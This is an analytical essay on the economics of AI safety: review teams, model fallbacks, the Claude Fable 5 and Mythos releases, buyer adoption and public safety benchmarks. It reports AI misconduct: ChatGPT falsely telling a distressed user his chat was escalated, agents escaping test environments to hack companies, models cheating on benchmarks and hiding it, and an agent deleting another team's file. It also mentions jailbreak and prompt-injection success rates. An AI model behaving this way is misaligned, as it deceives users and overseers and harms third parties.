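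Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that earlier in 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, because the law required it, child exploitation material. They were not looking for distress, so a user could spend weeks in a delusion without coming to their attention.

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, over nearly a month of conversation, that the fate of the world was in his hands. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the conversation, which ran to more than a million words, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). He found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. When Brooks asked the chatbot to report what had happened, it falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for review.

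Software can flag messages cheaply, but a person has to read each one it flags. Suppose it flags one message in 100,000. At the mid-2025 rate of 2.5 billion messages a day, reviewers would receive 25,000 a day. If each takes five minutes to read in context, the company needs about 260 reviewers on duty every day. If the software flags only one message in a million, the company needs 26 reviewers but will miss more people in trouble. The size of the review team therefore limits how sensitive the software can usefully be.

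Money alone doesn't seem to explain a very small team. Covering weekends and holidays might take 400 reviewers. At $100,000 each, they would cost $40 million a year, or about 0.1% of what OpenAI spent in 2025. Privacy is a better reason to keep the team small, since every added reviewer is another stranger reading users' private chats. But OpenAI accepts that intrusion when the goal is to improve its models. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to show that people read users' chats for this purpose, including some sensitive ones. *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the contractors number in the hundreds. Reading a sample of chats for quality is easier to plan than responding to every emergency, but the contrast still suggests that OpenAI can find readers when it expects their work to improve the product.

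The safeguards OpenAI describes publicly are mostly automated. *Helping people when they need it most* says that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to crisis lines, automatically blocks responses that its software identifies as breaking its safety rules, and is working with more than 90 physicians. There is a good case for automation, because an automatic response reaches someone during the conversation, whereas a reviewer may not read the conversation until the next day. More reviewers would help most if they could act quickly, or if the company used what they found to correct the model.

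Some safeguards need no reviewers and little computing power. ChatGPT now suggests a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI had shelved the idea for months. Cost probably doesn't explain the delay, since shorter sessions are cheaper to serve. Managers may have worried about engagement, or doubted that people would pay attention to the reminder.

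## When does offering less capability cut both cost and risk?

A company can cut both its serving cost and the risk of misuse by sending a request to a less capable model. Such a model usually costs less to run, and it gives less help to someone planning an attack.

Suppose a subscriber on a $20 flat plan sends 100 requests a month to a model that costs 5 cents an answer. Sending them all to a 1-cent model instead saves the company $4. The switch is profitable as long as the chance of renewal falls by less than 20 percentage points, because 20% of $20 is $4. But a safety check that switches only 5 requests saves 20 cents, which a one-point drop in the chance of renewal would cancel. The financial case for giving everyone a weaker model is therefore much stronger than the case for downgrading a few suspicious requests.

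The saving also depends on how the customer pays. If a developer pays twice the serving cost for each answer, the company makes $5 in profit on 100 answers from the stronger model and $1 on 100 from the weaker one. A company with spare computing therefore gives up $4 in profit per 100 answers by offering this developer the weaker model. The loss is smaller if computing is scarce, because the chips that the weaker model leaves free can serve other customers.

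Usage caps work similarly. They limit losses on heavy subscribers and slow down an attacker who needs thousands of attempts, at least until the attacker opens more accounts. Limiting very long chats also saves money, because the model processes the earlier messages again each time it replies, so the total processing grows faster than the chat. If each exchange adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes about 55,000 tokens over 10 exchanges and about 5 million over 100, roughly 90 times as many. Companies store earlier processing, which reduces this cost but doesn't eliminate it. Long chats also give a delusion like Allan Brooks's time to develop, and give an attacker more chances to talk a model out of its safeguards.

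Offering a weaker model reduces misuse risk only if that model isn't good enough for the attack and the attacker can't get equally useful help elsewhere, such as from a rival's model. Otherwise, the company saves money without making anyone safer.

### The fallback in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had offered to the general public, on 9 June 2026. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check every request for signs of misuse. At launch they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers). Anthropic sent flagged requests to its next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told users when this happened. Another safeguard, against helping people develop advanced AI models, was at first invisible to users.

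Published figures for how often the safeguards act differ more than a hundredfold because they measure different things. Anthropic said visible fallbacks occurred in less than 5% of sessions, while its estimate of about 0.03% of traffic covered only the hidden safeguard. A session can contain dozens of requests and counts as affected if even one falls back, so the share of requests that went to Opus was probably well below 5%.

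At that rate, the fallback can't have saved Anthropic much. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Fable 5 cost twice as much as the company's Opus models. If prices reflect serving costs and flagged sessions are of average length, moving every flagged session to Opus from its first message would cut the total serving cost by less than 2.5%. The saving could be somewhat larger because long sessions are more likely to set off a classifier, but Anthropic also has to run the classifiers on every request. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before launch.

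Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge subscribers by use until it had enough capacity to include the model again. This restriction would save far more than the fallback. The company openly attributed the restriction to scarce computing, but attributed the fallback to the risk of misuse.

The billing rules make the financial effect of a fallback harder to predict. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that customers pay Opus rates for an answer from Opus. If a classifier stops Fable partway through an answer, they also pay for what Fable had processed and written. If the classifier acts before Fable has written anything, customers pay for the blocked request in biology, distillation and AI development, but not in cybersecurity. Anthropic says these charges are meant to disrupt coordinated attacks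 on its safeguards and apply in the categories where it makes the fewest mistakes.

Suppose a customer who pays by use submits a 20,000-token document and gets a 1,000-token answer. Fable costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The table assumes that Opus costs half as much and that Anthropic bills the blocked request at Fable's input price.

| What happens | Customer pays |
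|---|---|
| Fable answers | 25 cents |
| A cybersecurity classifier acts first, and Opus answers | 12.5 cents |
| A biology classifier acts first, and Opus answers | 32.5 cents |

The table leaves out a credit that Anthropic gives customers because Opus can't reuse Fable's stored processing of the conversation. Even with the credit, a customer with a long document may pay more for Opus's weaker answer than for Fable's stronger one. In cybersecurity, where Anthropic says its classifiers are less accurate, a fallback halves Anthropic's revenue from the request.

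### Harmless questions

The classifiers stopped many harmless requests. In *Notes on Anthropic's Fable 5*, the software developer Addy Osmani gives examples that Opus answered instead of Fable: "What is a cell?", "what's your favorite lobe-finned fish?" and a request for help with nicotine withdrawal. Osmani suspected that government pressure had made the classifiers so sensitive.

In biology, at least, Anthropic made the decision before launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The broad fallback therefore let the company start selling Fable sooner, which was probably worth much more than the saving on flagged requests.

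In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Fable still handed over professional questions in fields such as virology and drug design. In September, the company said some users of the new Fable 5.1 would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic had a commercial reason to make these changes. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between models, told Axios his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

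Government pressure did affect the cybersecurity safeguards. On 12 June the United States imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

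By Anthropic's own account, the stricter classifier did little to reduce the danger. The company found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The classifier helped get the product back on sale, but someone who wanted help finding those vulnerabilities could still have got it from a cheaper model.

### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable's restriction on AI development originally worked differently from the others. When a classifier detected certain requests about building advanced AI models, Fable still answered, but with deliberately reduced effectiveness and without notifying the user. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of Fable's 319-page system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an analysis on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, quotes the original wording, in which Anthropic estimated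 that the safeguard would affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Researchers objected within hours of the release. Users can go elsewhere if they can see that a model is weaker, but if its answers are secretly weakened, they may blame their own ideas or build on a mistake. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes the former White House adviser Dean Ball, who thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate danger to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for the kind of research it was hindering elsewhere.

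Anthropic apologised the day after the release and said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses. Anthropic said a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false positives, but called choosing it "the wrong tradeoff".

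The hidden safeguard probably saved almost no computing, because Fable produced the weakened answers. But it fit another commercial interest, slowing down rivals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives a safety reason, that other developers might build equally dangerous models without comparable safeguards, but also notes that the company's terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models. Mowshowitz considers either motive legitimate and suggests that Anthropic may have had some of both. The apology addressed the secrecy but left the restriction in place, so it doesn't help distinguish the two motives.

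### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Two months before Fable, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the general public, citing the model's large increase in capabilities. It offered the model only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and repair weaknesses in important software. Anthropic said it wanted to release models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, and that it would first try new safeguards on a less risky Opus model. Willison, who quotes this plan in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, found the security risks credible and the delay reasonable.

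Others proposed explanations that had less to do with danger. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* describes a theory that Mythos was so expensive to run that Anthropic lacked the computing power for a full release. The price gives this some support, since Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, about five times the price of Opus.

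Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free usage, which a company could easily supply even if it lacked the computing capacity to serve the public. At list prices, $100 million buys 800 billion output tokens. ChatGPT would produce more than that in a day if it answered each of its 2.5 billion daily messages with 500 tokens.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that withholding Mythos hurt the company commercially. This implies that Anthropic was not short of computing capacity, since a company that could not serve more customers would lose few sales by turning them away. But Amodei has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and withholding the model could have hurt Anthropic even during a shortage, because it could have sold its limited capacity to the highest bidders.

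Anthropic may also have limited access to prevent copying. It says it has detected large-scale attempts to train competing models on Claude's answers, and a competitor can't do this with a model it can't access. Some people suspected that the limited release was marketing. *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes one sceptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and thought Anthropic was planting seeds "in the hype garden".

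Evidence about the model's ability can at least test whether the official reason was plausible. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish, which it did in three of ten attempts. It failed to complete another simulation.

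Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and concluded that Mythos Preview was a real and large advance in developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Sceptics had argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests, and that no catastrophe had followed its release. The gain in finding flaws was unclear, because the organisations with access to Mythos reported many more vulnerabilities than before, but spending on the search had also risen sharply.

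The danger Anthropic described was therefore real, though the evidence that the model can exploit flaws is stronger than the evidence that it can find them. This makes Anthropic's stated reason believable, but the company may also have had too few chips.

The timing of the later release doesn't settle the matter either. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* raises the cynics' question of why Anthropic released Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous. Anthropic answers that it had built the safeguards it promised in April. By June it had also made large new computing deals, cut the price by more than half and added a classifier against distillation. The main practical obstacles people had proposed all shrank in those two months, so nearly every theory is consistent with a June release.

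### What a restriction reveals about its motive

When two motives would lead a company to do the same thing, observers can infer little from its action about which one mattered. Suppose a company concerned only with misuse would have had a 90% chance of restricting Mythos, and a company concerned only with cost an 80% chance. An observer who initially thought the two motives equally likely should raise the probability that misuse was the motive only from 50% to 53% after seeing the restriction.

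The restriction saved Anthropic money, but that does not show that the company cared only about cost, just as OpenAI's removal of the ChatGPT router could not show whether cost or engagement mattered more. A company can care about both cost and safety, in which case it is useful to ask whether it would have kept the restriction if doing so had cost money.

Serving cost can sometimes be ruled out as a motive for limiting a release. In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages over about nine months, citing the risk of misuse. Users would download the model and run it themselves, so OpenAI would not have had to pay for their use. Critics still accused it of seeking publicity.

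The table lists observations that would help distinguish a concern about cost from a concern about misuse, and what has happened at Anthropic since June.

| Observation | If cost is the main reason | If misuse is the main reason | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing becomes more plentiful | The limits go | The limits stay until safeguards improve | Included Fable in its larger plans but kept the fallbacks |
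| Choice of requests to limit | Long and expensive ones | Dangerous topics, however short the request | Chose by topic |
| Customers who pay by use | They get the full model, because they are profitable | They face the same limits | Applied the same limits |
| Customers whose identity and purpose the company has checked | They face the same limits or pay more | They get fuller access | Gave some of them fuller access at the same price |

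The last row is the most informative. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model at the same price, but they differ in their safeguards. An answer from either should cost about the same to serve. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to anyone who paid by use, but offered Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. A shortage of computing power can't explain that difference. Protection from copying doesn't explain it well either, since Anthropic could have removed the cybersecurity safeguards and kept the one against distillation.

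Anthropic also limits its newer models according to what each can do in dangerous subjects, as one would expect if the company is worried about misuse. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, biology questions do not trigger a fallback from Opus 5, but Opus 5.5, which is more capable in biology, hands over professional questions in fields such as virology to another model.

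These observations make cost an unlikely main reason for the fallbacks. They can't show whether the motive was concern about misuse or fear of regulators, because either would lead a company to limit dangerous topics and make exceptions for vetted customers. They are also weak evidence of why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, when its computing capacity may have been much scarcer. Internal records of how much capacity was available that month, and of any plan to release the model if safeguards had been ready sooner, would be better evidence than the company's later conduct.

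The limits on subscriptions are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* shows that the expensive Max and Ultra plans now include Fable, while people on the cheaper Pro plan pay for it by use. Computing may still be too scarce to include it in every plan. But weak cheap plans also let a company charge more for its premium one, as in Ji and colleagues' model, and that incentive would remain even if computing became plentiful. So a limit that outlasts the shortage isn't necessarily there for safety. It matters whether the limit applies to dangerous requests or to everything a customer on a cheap plan might want.

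### When a weaker model is the riskier choice

A weaker model helps attackers less, but it can also serve everybody else worse. The person who asked about nicotine withdrawal needed a correct answer and posed no threat. Handing over a request reduces expected harm overall only if

**q · D > (1 − q) · e · L**

- *q* is the chance that the person asking intends serious harm.
- *D* is the expected damage that the weaker model would prevent in that case.
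- *e* is how much more often the weaker model gives an honest user a harmful answer.
- *L* is the average loss from such an answer.

Suppose one in 100,000 people who ask a certain virology question intends harm, and the weaker model would prevent $1 million of expected damage in that case. Falling back to the weaker model then has an expected benefit of $10 per request. If the weaker model gives a harmful answer two percentage points more often, at an average loss of $50, the expected cost is about $1, so the fallback is worthwhile. For the question about nicotine, the chance of malicious intent might be one in a billion. The expected benefit is then a tenth of a cent, which is less than the $1 expected cost, so the fallback does more harm than good.

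These numbers are invented, but they show why a company concerned only with safety should still care about a classifier's precision. Anthropic's new biology classifier reduced fallbacks by 85%. If it still catches the dangerous requests, as its tests indicated, the change made the service more useful without adding misuse risk, and probably prevented some bad medical answers too.

Cybersecurity is more complicated because the same skill can protect a system or break into it. Osmani reported that Fable found a software bug that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had missed. If a classifier sends a programmer who is checking their own code to a weaker model, a flaw may stay in the program until an attacker finds it with another tool. Anthropic's programmes for vetted users reduce this problem for organisations that qualify. Anthropic later relaxed the rule for everyone else too, and says that Fable 5.1 lets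 users look for vulnerabilities in source code.

Attackers can also target an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or document in the hope that the agent will follow them. Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos 5 got the best result so far on one external test of resistance to such attacks. By that measure, moving an agent to an older, cheaper model could make its user less safe.

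A cheaper model might also do more harm when a user is in distress, for example by missing an indirect sign that they are suicidal. But a more capable model isn't always better at this. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did somewhat worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that it largely corrected this by changing the instructions in its own app. A developer therefore has to test how each model handles distress, because it can't reliably infer this from price or general ability.

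Companies that charge a flat fee have a financial reason to use the cheaper model too often. When they send it a harmless request, they keep all the savings, while the user bears most of the loss from a worse answer and may never know that the better model would have got it right.

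## Does a reputation for safety win customers?

Safety can help a company's revenue in three ways. Business buyers may pay extra for a model they can rely on, the company may avoid losing customers over a visible failure, and people may keep using a product that serves them well for longer, even if each visit is shorter. The third has the best evidence, but that evidence comes from social media and video sites. Business buyers have moved towards the company best known for safety, though nobody has shown that they moved because of safety.

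### Why businesses chose Anthropic

Ramp, which handles corporate cards and invoices, tracks what share of its American business customers pay each AI company every month. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports that Anthropic first took the lead in April 2026, with 34.4% to OpenAI's 32.3%. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports 44.8% for Anthropic and 40.6% for OpenAI by October.

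Performance and price don't fully explain this. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, written after the February figures, says Anthropic won about 70% of contests with OpenAI among businesses buying AI for the first time. It did so even though its coding tool cost more than OpenAI's, had usage limits and performed about as well. Ramp's economist suggested that culture made the difference, and that choosing Claude had become a sign of identity after a backlash against OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of Defense.

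That explanation is speculative. Programmers may have noticed advantages that benchmarks miss, and people who objected to military work weren't necessarily looking for a more reliable model. By April the same economist saw cost, outages and worsening results as the main threats to Anthropic's lead, and did not mention safety.

Other measures of the market differ on who is ahead. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, reports estimates by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm with a stake in Anthropic. The original report, Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), carries a banner congratulating Anthropic on its stock market listing. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports a VentureBeat survey in which 162 businesses named their main platform for building agents.

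| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses that paid the company in October (Ramp) | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| Share of business spending on access to models (Menlo Ventures) | 55% | 31% |
| Businesses' main platform for agents in August (VentureBeat) | 11% | 33% |

*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that Ramp counts any payment, so a $20 subscription counts as much as a huge contract. That matters because 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue the two companies get from Ramp's customers. None of the three measures separates safety from coding ability, and engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department.

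Some buyers regard safety restrictions as a defect. According to Stratechery, the Department of Defense wanted to use Claude for any legal purpose, while Anthropic insisted on tighter limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The limits led to a dispute with the department, a very large customer, but they may also have attracted many smaller customers.

### Thompson's argument and the cynics' reply

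Ben Thompson of Stratechery argues in "Anthropic's Safety Superpower" that safety helps Anthropic because its staff sincerely believe in it. Its researchers can build a technology they expect to be extraordinarily powerful while seeing themselves as careful enough to handle it. Their convictions, the company's mission and its business interests all favour the same decisions. In Thompson's account, OpenAI fell into serious internal conflict after ChatGPT turned it from a research lab into a consumer company, and it lost many talented people to Anthropic. If he is right, safety wins customers indirectly, by winning over employees who build better models.

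Thompson's examples are policies that serve both safety and profit. When Anthropic launched Fable, it began keeping all customers' data for 30 days, even on business plans where it had promised to keep none. It said it needed the data to detect attempts to get round its safeguards and would not train on them. Thompson points out that the data would be very valuable for training, and suspects that Anthropic will eventually use them that way if the policy doesn't drive away many customers. He compares the company to Apple, which presents self-serving decisions as good for users and has often been right. He respects this alignment of motives but also fears it, because people convinced of their own good intentions can justify almost anything.

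Cynics reply that the warnings are marketing, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling buyers that the model is powerful. Thompson has some sympathy for this view. The warnings could still be sincere, since a sincere warning can also work as an advertisement. Cynics and those who believe Anthropic is sincere disagree about what it would do if a safety measure clearly lost money, and policies that help both safety and sales can't settle that. The dispute with the Department of Defense is better evidence of sincerity because Anthropic put government business at risk, although the publicity may have made up for it.

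The change in data retention also shows that a single policy may matter little to buyers. Anthropic's share of Ramp's businesses rose by ten percentage points between April and October, so there was no mass departure. Some customers may have disliked the policy but stayed because they thought no rival model was as good.

### After a visible failure

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies.

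OpenAI's business customers did not leave in large numbers. The share of Ramp's businesses using OpenAI was eight percentage points higher in October than in April, and had not changed since September. Ramp's customers also increased their spending on OpenAI's tokens by 2.1% in October, and on Anthropic's by 0.5%. Adoption could have risen between April and July and dipped afterwards, but any loss must have been small or soon recovered.

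One likely reason is that the break-in hurt another company, not OpenAI's customers. Another is that dissatisfied customers may have had no safer supplier to switch to. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks that month and that all five cheated.

Switching can also be difficult. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) describes an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Among those whose company had replaced the model in a working product during the past year, 70% said it took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% said it took more than a month. 13% said it took almost no effort. Ramp had called the cost of switching between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models minimal, which is probably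 true for a programmer choosing a coding tool but not for a company that has built an application around one model. When switching is difficult, a supplier is less likely to lose customers after a failure, but buyers also have more reason to check a model before they commit to it.

Consumers have not abandoned ChatGPT either. It grew from about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025 to 1.2 billion in December 2026, despite wrongful-death lawsuits and reports of delusions. It might have grown faster without the bad publicity. ChatGPT's flattery of users in April 2025 had quicker consequences, because they could see it in their own conversations.

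### What social media and video sites learned about quality

Social media and video sites have run much longer experiments than chatbot companies have published. Most of them rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, such as the chance that a user will click or comment. They can also use a quality score, or ask a sample of users whether a post was worth their time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises the evidence on these other signals, drawing on a workshop with staff from seven major platforms. In three cases, short-term and long-term results differed.

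| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed several quality signals for a random group of users | About 0.4% more posts viewed after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| YouTube gave "trashy" or tabloid-style videos a lower rank | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in a comparison group after three months |
| In 2012, YouTube began to rank by watch time as well as clicks | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |

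Platforms typically decide whether to launch a change using tests that last one or two weeks. If they had relied only on such tests, Facebook would have dropped its quality signals and YouTube would have kept promoting trashy videos. The same problem could affect the 48-hour tests that Slingshot AI used to choose instructions for Ash.

Despite these results, engagement and retention can rise together. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking by predicted engagement raises retention, and that adding measures of quality can raise it further. But the long-term evidence is thin. The later Facebook result and the YouTube result on trashy videos come from two books, and Cunningham and colleagues don't say how large either later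 effect was.

Higher retention doesn't show that people are better off. Changes to ranking rarely affected well-being by as much as 0.05 standard deviations within six months, and a Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being after one major change. These averages could mask harm to a few people, such as those with eating disorders who see many diet videos.

How far this carries over to chatbots depends on whether users find out when an answer is bad. Someone who clicks on a misleading headline is disappointed within seconds, and may open the app less often after enough disappointments. A programmer soon finds out when a chatbot's code doesn't run. But if a chatbot encourages a woman in a quarrel with her sister, she may lose touch with her sister and never blame the chatbot. Accurate code should therefore improve long-run retention more reliably than honest personal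 advice does.

The evidence from chatbots is mixed. Instructing Ash to be honest raised user retention, and the appeal of warmth mostly faded during the four-week British trial. But users' attachment to the warm chatbots grew over the same weeks, which could keep people coming back. No chatbot company appears to have published a two-year experiment like Facebook's.

A chatbot company with flat subscriptions has more to gain from such an experiment than a social media company. If customers pay $20 a month and 90% renew each month, the average customer stays for ten months and pays $200. If 91% renew, the average rises to about 11 months and $222. A change that shortens visits but raises renewal by one percentage point brings in $22 more per customer and also reduces serving costs. A social media company that relies on advertising would first lose revenue from the shorter visits. Detecting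 a one-point difference takes roughly 14,000 customers in each group and at least one billing cycle, which is easy for OpenAI but hard for a small start-up.

### Why buyers can't reward what they can't see

Anyone can check Anthropic's promise to keep Claude free of ads by opening the app. A claim that a model is safe is much harder to check, so a company may not profit from safety even when its customers want it.

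Suppose businesses would pay $130 a month for a carefully built model and $100 for a careless one, and the extra care costs the supplier $10 a month per customer. Both sides would gain from the careful model. But if half the suppliers are careful and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most $115 for either. A careful supplier earns $10 less than a careless one, so it has a reason to skip the extra care while claiming to be safe. If every supplier does this, buyers learn to expect careless models and pay only $100. Each buyer and its supplier together lose $20 a month, which is the $30 of extra value minus the $10 cost of care.

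Buyers can learn something from using a model themselves, but rare failures take a long time to appear. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, a business would have to observe about 30,000 tasks without a failure. It would also have to be able to recognise failures, and it could not rely on the model to report them, because most of the models that cheated in the British tests would not admit it.

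Cheating can make a model look more capable. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, reports that 22 models passed an average of 41.5% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions. A buyer who compared models by pass rate would have been paying partly for the ability to find the answers. Strict instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when given them.

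Even an outside audit's results depend on how thoroughly the auditor looks for cheating. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from the same benchmark, while the equivalent share in Dreadnode's test was about 15% of all attempts. The models and conditions may have differed, but the gap is large enough that a single low figure is hard to trust.

Customers know even less about what companies do internally. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that AI companies have often not applied safeguards to the models they use in-house.

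### Public comparisons of models

Independent tests can partly solve this problem, because one organisation can do the checking for thousands of buyers. The AI security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Most other published data on AI safety come from the developers, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a translation of a TechCrunch article.

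One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. These are some of the results:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
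|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Differences this large would matter to a business that leaves agents to work unsupervised. But a buyer can't rely on one benchmark or on the developer's name, because Google made both the worst model in this table and the two that best resisted prompt injection. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

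A low failure rate can also be misleading, because people can keep trying. Attempts to get help with chemical weapons broke GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 1.4% of the time. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, unless OpenAI closed the account first.

Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety as well as capability. The tracker is too new to have affected sales. SpaceXAI's share of Ramp's businesses rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October, the fastest growth of any AI company that month, but its customers could not yet have seen Grok's score. If those customers wanted an honest agent and only lacked the information, Grok's growth should now slow, or SpaceXAI should hurry to fix the problem. If neither happens, price or convenience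 probably matters more to them.

Some buyers may reasonably accept a vulnerable model for a lower price. Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses paid an average of $0.13 per million tokens for open models, which they can run themselves, and about $0.70 for closed ones. A company that uses a model only on its own trusted documents faces little risk from prompt injection.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, which also makes the results harder for outsiders to check. It says it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes. It worked with Nvidia on 12 further benchmarks but still published the result in which Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection, which is some evidence of its independence.

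### Harm that falls on other people

Better information would lead customers to pay for protection against harm that they would suffer themselves. It would do much less for everyone else.

| Risk | Who suffers most | A customer's own reason to pay for prevention |
|---|---|---|
| An agent fakes its results or deletes files | The customer | Strong |
| An attacker uses prompt injection to steal data | The customer and the people in its records | Strong, but only for its own losses |
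| A model rejects job applicants unfairly | The applicants | Weak, unless they can sue |
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Strangers | Almost none |
| A developer's internal agents attack another company | That company | None |
| People lose control of an advanced AI system | Everyone | Almost none |

Customers could be victims of a biological attack, but each customer's share of the loss is tiny. Suppose an attack would do $10 billion of damage, spread evenly over 8 billion people, and one customer's choice of a safer supplier would reduce the chance of an attack by one in a million. That choice is worth $10,000 to the world and about a ten-thousandth of a cent to the customer. The safeguards may also inconvenience the customer, as Fable 5's false alarms about harmless biology questions did.

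Customers have even less influence over tests that go wrong. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker describes a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. The people at risk in such an incident may not be the developer's customers, and how carefully a developer isolates its experiments makes no difference to the quality of the coding assistant it sells.

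Some customers will still choose a company out of concern for strangers, and a few of those who objected to OpenAI's military agreement may have done so. Employees may have more influence. A researcher with several job offers can ask former colleagues how each company treats its safety staff and turn down a careless one. If Thompson is right about why talented people went to Anthropic, some precautions that don't win customers may help a company recruit researchers.

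## What do economic models say about a company's incentive to invest in safety?

How much a company gains from investing in safety depends partly on what its rivals do. Economists and governance researchers have studied this with simple mathematical models and reached different conclusions about competition. In the older models, competition leads companies to take fewer precautions, because precautions slow them down. Competition has the opposite effect in a model from October 2026, where companies spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit, because errors cost them money and a company with fewer errors can take business from its rivals.

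### Races to be first

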